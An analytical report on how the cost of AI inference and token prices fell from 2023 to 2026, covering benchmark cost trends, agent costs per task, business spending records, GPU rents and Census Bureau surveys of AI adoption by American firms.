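The cost of reaching a given score fell much faster on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, than either study found for AIME. It halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or fell about 64-fold per year. GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B later reached it for about 0.14 cents. Different ways of fitting the trend give halving times between 1.7 and 2.4 months. The trend uses 2025 prices for older open-weight models, which may have cost more at release.

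| Measure | Period | Annual factor of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-pass, AIME 2024 | May 2024 – February 2025 | 3.2 |
| Benchmark run, GPQA Diamond | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5.3 |
| Benchmark run, AIME | April 2024 – November 2025 | 11.7 |
| Cost-of-pass, MATH-500 | May 2024 – February 2025 | 24.5 |
| Cost per task, WeirdML | Mid-2023 – mid-2025 | 64 |

Epoch AI's per-token range of 9 to 900 is much higher than the 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress*, which gives the growing number of tokens per answer as one reason for the difference. But WeirdML's costs include every token, and they still fell about as fast as Epoch's median. The WeirdML and Epoch series both follow the cheapest model at each score from the moment a model first reaches it, and both include 2023. These choices probably explain at least as much of the difference as the token counts do.

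### Is the cost of inference a lasting burden?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argues that AI progress increasingly depends on costs that users pay again with every use. In OpenAI's published results for o1, using 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. By comparison, 100 times more reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems correctly, raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more RL.

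Much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. In one of Ord's examples, the reasoning is about 30 times longer. RL was cheap to expand while it was a tiny part of training, but once it uses as much computing as the rest of training, expanding it another tenfold raises the total cost of training 5.5-fold. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mainly from more inference.

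In February 2026 Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain replied that new abilities may be expensive at first but don't stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Denain estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold, after allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token.

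These figures imply that GPT-5.2's tokens cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's, even though the cost of the task fell by two thirds. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI raised its output price from $10 for GPT-5.1 to $14 for GPT-5.2 and argued that better token efficiency should make complex tasks cheaper overall. The FrontierMath case fits that argument, but it is a single comparison. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the low end of Denain's estimate of 5 to 10.

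Denain also questions the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. The figure relies on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and better training methods could make RL more efficient.

The two arguments mostly apply to different buyers. Ord is right that each new record tends to be expensive, and *The Price of Progress* supports this. Denain is also right that the same score soon gets cheaper to reach. A company with a fixed task, such as sorting invoices, can therefore wait for the price to fall, while one that needs the best model to keep up with its rivals will keep facing high costs.

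In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks whether agents are getting more expensive relative to people. METR, which tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length. For GPT-5, the result was about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the same as the hourly cost of a human software engineer. Ord calls the results moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

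The evidence looks weaker than that. Ord notes that METR estimated prices for OpenAI's newer models from the price of o1, an expensive older model. The method also divides the maximum budget for any task by the time horizon, and some tasks that use up that budget are much longer than the horizon. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of about $1.29. For successive leading models, successful attempts near the time horizon cost roughly 3% as much as human work, with no upward trend. These figures exclude failed attempts, but they suggest that total costs have risen mainly because agents take on longer tasks.

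### What agents cost per task

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. An agent working on one of these problems used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most were input tokens, because the agent sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step.

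Costs also varied between attempts at the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which levelled off at intermediate costs. In the most expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Bai and colleagues also found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

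The cost of a task depends on the types of token used as well as the total. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% of a coding agent's tokens at low reasoning effort but 27% of the cost at Kimi K3's list prices. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. A change in the output price or the caching discount can therefore affect an agent's bill far more than the token counts suggest.

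*Claw-Eval* (2026) measures what it costs to get reliable work from an agent. It runs each task three times and divides the cost of the three attempts by the share of tasks that the agent solves all three times.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Tasks solved in all three attempts | Cost per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 68.3% | $2.06 |
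| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |

GLM 5 Turbo reliably solved nearly as many tasks as GPT 5.4 did, at about a fifth of the cost. Switching would save a buyer almost as much as a year of price declines at the rate measured on GPQA Diamond.

These agent studies each compare models over a short period, so they do not give an annual rate of decline in cost. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which should lower the cost of agent tasks unless chip prices or sellers' margins rose enough to offset the gain.

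## What businesses pay for AI, from marketplace and spending records

Benchmark costs show what a buyer could pay for a given score. Marketplaces and payment companies record what buyers actually paid, which also depends on the models they chose. The average price per token on the largest marketplace hardly changed through 2025, although models at every level of quality got much cheaper. The average then fell sharply in 2026.

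### Better models at the same average price

Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter's public pages to collect model prices starting in July 2023 and daily token use starting in January 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent token use. The researchers therefore checked many of their results against usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which probably has more large, established customers.

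When models are grouped by their score on a combined benchmark index, the cheapest input price for a GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or 32 per year. The average price paid for input, weighted by tokens, however, stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025, while the average for output moved between about $2 and $4.

Buyers were moving to better models. The index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 in December. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, for example, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. New versions of closed models often cost about the same as the ones they replace, so these upgrades improve quality without changing the average price.

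Most buyers still chose models below the best available. In December 2025 the highest score on the index was above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and $0.16 for legal work.

Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same index score, after adjusting for model age, creator and some technical features. Even so, most tokens went to closed models. The working paper's introduction puts the open-weight share "consistently below 30%", but its data show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling to 25% by December. The researchers suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers value open-weight models less because of weaker support, privacy concerns or a less familiar brand.

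The 2026 version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by three of the four authors, uses only the OpenRouter data. Demirer and colleagues still include the thousandfold price fall and the 90% discount in the abstract, but no longer list the estimate of how buyers respond to price among the main findings. A passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* compares AI models with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their capabilities grew enormously. AI models have become both much cheaper and much more capable.

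### The fall in 2026

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, published in September 2026, reported that the effective price paid by the company's business customers had fallen 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68. Based on figures Phillips (2026) reported in the Axios article *The AI boom has a new complication*, the price was about $0.63 by late October. On 11 November, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the price had fallen 21% over the previous month, which implies a price of roughly $0.50.

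Silicon Data, which sells price data on AI computing, publishes a broader index that peaked at $2.07 in late May. Phillips reported in October that the index had just fallen below $1, but it had also been below $1 on 31 August, when it stood at 97 cents, according to *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. In early November the index was at 89 cents, down 7% in a week, according to 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026).

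OpenRouter's average price fell the most. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports an 83% drop between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November.

| Series | What it covers | 2026 peak | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Business purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22, late February | About $0.50 |
| Silicon Data | More than 400 models, closed and open-weight | $2.07, late May | $0.89 |
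| OpenRouter | Paid use on its own marketplace | Not reported | 83% below early January |

Measuring from the peak makes the year's fall look larger. Silicon Data's index nearly doubled between its launch in December 2025 and May 2026, according to 财联社's *token支出指数较5月份高点大幅下跌近20%* (2026), so the early November reading, though 57% below the peak, was only about 15% below the starting level.

Ramp's peak also changed, from $1.15 in March in the September release to $1.22 in late February in the October figures. Ramp does not appear to have explained the change. The most likely reason is that some transactions were recorded late. In September, Ramp raised its estimate of July spending per employee at the heaviest-spending firms from about $7,400 to $8,000 because more July transactions had arrived. New customers who bring past records with them could have the same effect. The revision barely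 affects the trend, since $0.68 is 44% below the new peak instead of 41% below the old one, but it is a reason not to read much into the latest few weeks of Ramp's series.

### What the weights do

An average price can weight each model by the number of tokens customers buy or by the money they spend on it. Suppose customers buy 9 million tokens from one model at $1 per million and 1 million tokens from another at $9 per million. They spend $18 on 10 million tokens, so the average weighted by tokens is $1.80 per million. They spend half of the money on each model, so the average weighted by spending is $5 per million. Weighting by spending always gives the higher average when prices differ, because expensive models count for more.

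The Grid's *Grid Intelligence Indices* (2026) gives a spending-weighted price of $4.36 per million tokens on 2 September, but dividing the total daily spending it reports, $19.4 million, by 17.43 trillion tokens gives an average of only $1.11. Spending and token use had both risen by 28.2% in a week, so the average price per token was unchanged, while the spending-weighted price had fallen by 31.6%. Part of the difference comes from the basket, which The Grid says includes only the models that make up 95% of spending and weights them by their spending over the past 14 days.

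Phillips calls Silicon Data's index volume-weighted, but Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, a post on a forum for British investment professionals, calls it expenditure-weighted. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* describes a "normalized blended rate" across frontier and open-weight providers. Phillips is probably right, because the index's reading of 97 cents on 31 August is close to The Grid's $1.11 and far from its $4.36.

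Ramp's effective price comes from the bills and usage records of firms that manage their token spending through Ramp. These firms are somewhat more technology-heavy than Ramp's usual sample, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Spending is also concentrated, with 1% of businesses accounting for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The effective price therefore mostly reflects what a small group of heavy users pays, and a typical firm may pay a different price.

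### Price cuts, cheaper models and cached tokens

Price cuts lower all of these averages, and there were large cuts in 2026. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced its own cuts in August (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Fortune). Between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents.

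The average price paid also falls when buyers switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. Some companies now set defaults that steer employees towards mid-tier models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. On Ramp, the frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. This shift probably explains only a small part of the fall in the average price. Frontier models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, and if their share of tokens was still about 45%, frontier tokens cost about 2.8 times as much as other tokens on average. At that ratio, the shift from 53% to 45% would lower the average price by about 7%.

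Switching to open-weight models affects the indexes differently. Ramp's index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who leaves for DeepSeek drops out of it. On OpenRouter the same switch lowers the average, and in early November one cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, handled about a quarter of all tokens there. This difference is probably the main reason OpenRouter's average fell so much further than Ramp's.

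Cached tokens can lower the effective price even if no seller cuts a price and no buyer changes model. Agents rely heavily on caching because they resend their history at every step. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were one cause of the decline. Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5.5 show how strong the effect can be, leaving aside the surcharge for storage:

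| | Price per million | Short sessions | Long agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.20 | 50% of tokens | 90% of tokens |
| New input | $4 | 45% | 8% |
| Output | $20 | 5% | 2% |
| Effective price | | $2.90 | $0.90 |

The shares in this example are invented, but real discounts appear to be large in Ramp's data. Ramp quotes a price of roughly $10 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable 5. In July the model made up 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4% of the money they spent with Anthropic, so a Fable token cost 1.9 times the Anthropic average. That average was about $1.15 per million tokens at the start of August, which puts Fable's effective price at around $2.20. Caching is the most likely reason for most of the gap between this and the quoted price.

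The average price, which was flat in 2025, also leaves out caching discounts. If caching grew during the year, the price buyers paid after discounts was already falling.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For large changes, it is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

elasticity = ln(growth factor of tokens) / ln(old price / new price)

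If the price halves and token use doubles, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same. A lower price raises spending when the elasticity is above one and reduces it when the elasticity is below one.

The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist who argued that using coal more efficiently could increase the total amount burned. For AI, the resource is computing. Demirer and colleagues show that if token prices equal the cost of production, total spending equals the cost of the computing used, so the paradox requires a price elasticity of demand above one. Growth in token use alone is not enough, because people buy more of most things when they get cheaper.

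To estimate the elasticity, the researchers compared different hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day, which removes the effect of model quality. They also adjusted for lasting differences between hosts. The estimate was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. At that elasticity, halving the price would raise spending by only 8%, and the margin of error includes elasticities below one.

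The whole market's response is smaller than this. If two hosts each sell 100 tokens of the same model and one lowers its price by 10%, it might then sell 111 tokens, with nine of the extra 11 coming from customers who left the other host. That host's elasticity is about 1.1, but the market has grown by only two tokens. If both hosts had cut their prices, neither would have gained customers from the other. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends many requests to cheap hosts, so part of the measured response may be due to this routing.

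The researchers therefore see their estimate as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They say the response could be stronger over several years, because firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI.

### Token use soared while spending stalled

In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) uses records from 2026 to calculate elasticities of 4.3 for Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter, both far above 1.11. He reports that token use on Ramp grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold while the price fell 43%, but these figures are inconsistent. If spending grew 4.7-fold on 11.1 times as many tokens, the price fell 58%, and the elasticity is 2.8.

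| Data | Token use | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Tunguz's figures | × 11.1 | × 4.7 | 2.8 |
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November | × 44 | × 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Large AI models, October to November | +79% | +8% | 1.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks to mid-November | +39% | 0% | 1.0 |

The October-to-November comparison comes from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), which does not name its dataset. According to EconoTimes, OpenRouter's own estimate of elasticity was 5.5 for the second quarter and 1.2 for October to mid-November. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, mistakenly describes elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". Flat spending means an elasticity of one, while an elasticity of zero would mean that token use did not respond to price at all.

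The ratios in the table are not elasticities like the 1.11 estimate, because they attribute all growth in token use to lower prices. Models also improved, agents spread and more firms adopted AI, all of which would have raised token use even at constant prices. For example, if OpenRouter's token use would have grown by 20% in the latest four weeks without a price fall, lower prices would account for growth of only 16%, and the elasticity would be about 0.45. The high ratios from earlier in the year are therefore compatible with a weak response to price, and the recent ratios suggest one.

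Business spending on AI tokens slowed abruptly. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly token spending grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. In August and September it was flat while token use kept rising, which Kharazian told Phillips had not happened before. AI spending then rose 1.65% in October, to a new peak. Kharazian also says in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most, although median spending per employee among Ramp's top 1% of firms rose 9% in October.

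Ramp and OpenRouter data cover only part of the market. Tunguz notes that corporate card data miss direct contracts with the AI companies and sales through cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which Tunguz takes as a sign that cheaper AI can raise total spending. But that growth came before the summer price cuts, and much of it followed the release of better models, so it doesn't show how buyers respond to price alone.

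### Why GPU rents rose

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which many companies rent by the hour. Rents at neoclouds, firms that specialize in leasing AI chips, rose 48% in the year to November 2026, according to Tunguz. EconoTimes reports that between October and November they rose 4.4% for Nvidia's older A100 chip, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the newer B200.

Rising rents and falling token prices are compatible because a rent pays for an hour of computing, and the number of tokens produced in that hour can change:

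computing cost per token = hourly rent / tokens per hour

A GPU that rents for $2 an hour and produces 2 million tokens an hour costs $1 per million tokens. If the rent rises 48% to $2.96 and output triples to 6 million tokens, the cost falls to 49 cents per million. Providers can get more tokens from each chip by shrinking models, reusing stored text and sending easy questions to smaller models. Tunguz judges that these savings have outpaced the rise in rents.

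Rents rise when demand for computing grows faster than the supply of chips. If token use increases 11-fold, as it did on Ramp, and each chip handles three times as many tokens, the work still needs almost four times as many chips. The Jevons paradox may still hold for total computing, which can keep growing while spending on tokens is flat, as long as sellers accept lower margins or use capacity they have already paid for.

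Phillips concludes from the two trends that the industry's costs are "underwater" and getting worse, but the trends alone can't show that because they leave out how many tokens each GPU produces. Higher rents also don't reach every AI company at once. The neocloud CoreWeave raised its prices by 30% to 50% when leases came up for renewal, so a customer with a long lease keeps the old price until it renews.

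### Are tokens sold below cost?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money in autumn 2026, but they may still have made a profit on the tokens they sold. For example, a company that sells $100 of tokens that cost $60 to produce makes $40 on them, but loses $15 overall if it spends another $55 on research, training new models and staff. If the two companies were instead selling tokens for less than the cost of producing them, prices might have to rise once investors stopped covering the difference.

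Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and in the example it is 40%. Tunguz asks whether cheaper serving will keep the leading laboratories' margins above 40% in 2027, which implies that they were above that level in late 2026. If so, the laboratories sold the average token for at least 1.7 times its direct cost. Open-weight model prices, as far as they are a guide to cost, also suggest that the laboratories charge more than their direct cost, because hosts with no other business to subsidise them sell comparable models for about a tenth of the price.

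An average margin can be positive even when some products lose money. A heavy user on a flat monthly subscription may cost more to serve than the fee, and a steep promotional discount may push one model's price below cost while other models make up the loss. The margin also depends on accounting choices, such as whether a company counts the computing used by non-paying customers as a cost of sales or as marketing.

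Commitments to buy computing are the more immediate danger to the companies. Charles-Henry Monchau, investment chief at the Swiss bank Syz, points out in 财联社's September report that falling token prices shrink revenue while the laboratories' computing commitments stay the same. A laboratory that has reserved more computing than it can sell still has to pay for the idle chips, so it could lose money even though each additional token costs little to produce. Raising prices would make the problem worse if customers bought less and more chips sat idle.

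## Government surveys of AI use by American firms

The main official source on AI use by American firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023. Marketplace and payment records can't show what share of all firms use AI, because they cover firms that already buy it. The share of firms using AI, as measured by BTOS, rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 25% in early November 2026, but a large part of the rise comes from a broader question the Bureau introduced in November 2025.

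### How the survey works

The U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample leaves out farms, railways, investment funds, religious organisations and government. It also covers only businesses with employees, so it doesn't count AI use by self-employed people who work alone.

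Until autumn 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It also asked whether they thought they would be using AI in that way in the next six months. Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". The form listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* also counts data analytics and predictive analytics. Two owners who run the same accounting software could reasonably give different answers.

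Response is voluntary, and only about one business in ten takes part. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), reports an average of about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025. The Bureau reweights the responses so that states, sectors and size groups count in the right proportions. But reweighting can't correct the results if AI users are more likely to respond than similar firms that don't use AI. If 18% of firms used AI and those firms were a fifth more likely to respond, the survey would show about 21%. If this bias stayed constant, it would distort the estimated level of AI use much more than the trend.

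Small changes between surveys mean little. With 20,000 responses and a rate near 20%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of more than half a percentage point between two surveys. Consecutive surveys also go to different panels. In early 2026 the rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks, but the panel with the lower figure had reported 17.3% in its previous survey, 12 weeks earlier. Comparing a panel's answers with its own previous ones, or averaging six consecutive surveys, removes most of this noise.

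### The series and its breaks

| Period | Question asks about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | Same | 5.4% |
| September 2025 | Same | 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 19 April 2026 | Same | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
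| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Same | 25.0% |

The first two figures come from Schneider's *Companies using AI have nearly doubled* (2024), and the third from Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation. The rest are Census figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026. It dates each reading by when the Bureau collected the answers, about two weeks after the period they describe, so its figure for 3 May is the table's figure for 19 April.

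On 17 November 2025, the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" in the question with "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could now answer yes. The measured rate rose by more than seven percentage points between two surveys about two months apart, after a government shutdown had interrupted collection. At the previous year's pace, AI use would have grown by little more than half a point in that time, so the new wording probably accounts for nearly all of the increase.

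No single multiplier can convert the old series into the new one, because the change in wording affected some industries much more than others. Allen finds that the rate rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. Manufacturers were apparently using AI more in the office than on the production line. The new wording also removed most of the lead in AI use that firms with one to four employees had held over medium-sized firms.

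Changes within each series are still meaningful, but the speed of growth before and after the break is hard to compare. The old measure rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. The new one rose by 7.3 points, or 42%, in the 46 weeks to 4 October 2026. Growth was therefore faster in percentage points but slower in relative terms. The two series also count different activities, so neither comparison shows whether firms were taking up AI faster.

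Even within one series, a short trend for a small group can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Judging by the response shares Allen reports, only about 440 firms with 250 or more employees responded to each survey in late 2025. Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the rate for these firms, under the broader question, then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

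The second change of wording followed an executive order directing federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the examples with new ones that include generative tools for marketing and coding. These might remind some firms of uses they would otherwise forget, but the unfamiliar name might confuse others.

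The share answering yes has barely changed so far, but more firms are unsure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% answered "do not know", compared with 10–11% in late 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The Bureau counts these firms in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. If 13.9% were unsure in the survey that gave a rate of 25.0%, about 29% of the firms that answered yes or no were using AI.

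### What firms use AI for

The Bureau added a longer set of AI questions between November 2025 and February 2026 and pooled the answers from all six panels. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse the roughly 117,000 responses and find that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function.

Of these firms, 57% used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, which fits the large jump in reported AI use in manufacturing when the question stopped being limited to production.

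Bonney and colleagues also report answers to the Bureau's separate questions about workers' use of AI. Workers used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had staff using AI without reporting its use in a business function. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing, 50% to search for information or technical help, and 47% to analyse documents.

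Official adoption rates for roughly the same period range from 10% for use in production to 18% for use in any function and 23% for use in workers' tasks. The rates differ mostly because some survey questions count more casual use than others.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. Two thirds of users said AI only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. Firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts, but also tended to perform better commercially. These are correlations, and successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI.

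AI use varies widely by industry. In spring 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. Growth reached small firms later. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau found an increase only among firms with at least 20 employees. By October, the rate for firms with one to four employees averaged 23.3% over six surveys, up from below 20% in the spring.

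### How weighting by employment raises the rate

The supplement's rate of AI use is 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The second figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

The effect is large because nearly all firms are small but most employees work for large ones. Adoption rates by size class from October 2026, combined with the shares of firms and employees that Allen reports, show how it arises:

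| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employees | Firms using AI | Points added, firms weighted equally | Points added, weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.8% | 21.7 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | | | | 23.3% | 34.3% |

Each entry in the last two columns is the size class's adoption rate multiplied by its share of firms or employees. The 22.8% for the smallest class is an estimate that combines four narrower classes. Firms with 250 or more employees add 0.4 percentage points to the ordinary rate but 22.9 to the employment-weighted rate.

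The table groups together all firms with at least 250 employees. A full calculation would weight each firm by its number of employees, so a firm with 25,000 would count a hundred times as much as one with 250. The very largest firms also tend to use AI the most, which probably explains why the supplement shows a proportionally wider gap, from 18% to 32%.

The two rates already differed in the 2018 Annual Business Survey, before chatbots were widely used. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, reports that fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five AI-related technologies in the survey, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%, more than three times as high. By the winter of 2025–26, the weighted rate was less than twice the ordinary one. The surveys define AI differently, but the comparison suggests that adoption has become less concentrated in large firms.

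An employment-weighted rate also relies heavily on a few respondents. Firms with 250 or more employees supply about 2% of BTOS responses but account for two thirds of the weighted rate in the table. If their adoption rate were wrong by five percentage points, the weighted rate would be wrong by almost three, while the ordinary rate would hardly change.

### Do firms do what they plan?

BTOS asks firms about both current and planned AI use, so readers can compare firms' plans with the use reported six months later. The comparison slightly understates how many firms followed through, because the question on plans covers six months and the one on current use covers two weeks. A business that uses AI once a quarter could correctly say it will use AI and still be missing from the later count.

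| When firms stated their plans | Expected rate within six months | Rate about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Early 2025 | About 9% | About 9% |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% |
| April 2026 | 23% at most | 24.6% |

In February 2024, firms expected the rate of AI use to rise by 1.2 percentage points by early autumn. It rose by only about 0.3 points, to 5.7%, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The 5.7% figure follows from the growth that Allen reports for the next 12 months.

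Firms' plans predicted AI use better when adoption sped up. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen finds that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. Goldschlag notes that planned use had started to climb in August 2024, while current use was still following its earlier trend. Planned use therefore started to climb several months before growth in actual use sped up.

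The 22% rate that firms expected in the supplement was also nearly right. Six months after each of the six surveys, between mid-May and late July 2026, the rate averaged 21.1%. Firms had planned a rise of about four points, and the actual rise was just over three. Bonney and colleagues instead count from April and describe the 22% as a forecast for autumn 2026. That forecast was too low, because the rate had already passed 23% in August. Counting from the survey dates is fairer, since firms answered the question between November and February.

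More recently, firms underestimated how much their AI use would grow. In the surveys up to early May 2026, no more than about 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By 4 October the share using it was 24.6%, and the change to "Super Intelligence" could not yet have affected that figure.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' plans with their later use of AI from 2023 to 2026 and finds a similar sequence. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then faster, and then close to their plans. In the third quarter of 2023, for example, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to the technology news site TechInformed's account of the paper. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms are learning to judge their own uses of AI. The faster growth in autumn 2026, after their data end,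 makes it less certain that this improvement will last.

The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, which summarises the paper, reports an average error of less than two percentage points. This accuracy is less impressive given that the national rate rose by only about two points in the year from autumn 2023. The same error would be modest in late 2026, when a quarter of firms used AI.

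Plans stated between about April and September 2025 can't be tested properly. Firms were predicting their use of AI in producing goods or services, but six months later the Bureau was asking about its use in any business function. Comparing those plans with the later figures would make firms look far too cautious. The renaming in October 2026 creates a similar but probably smaller problem for plans stated since late April 2026.

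The predicted total can also be accurate when many individual firms' predictions are wrong. If four firms plan to start using AI and don't, while four others start without having planned to, the total is exactly right even though eight firms were wrong. Schneider reports that about 14% of firms already using AI in early 2024 did not expect to continue.

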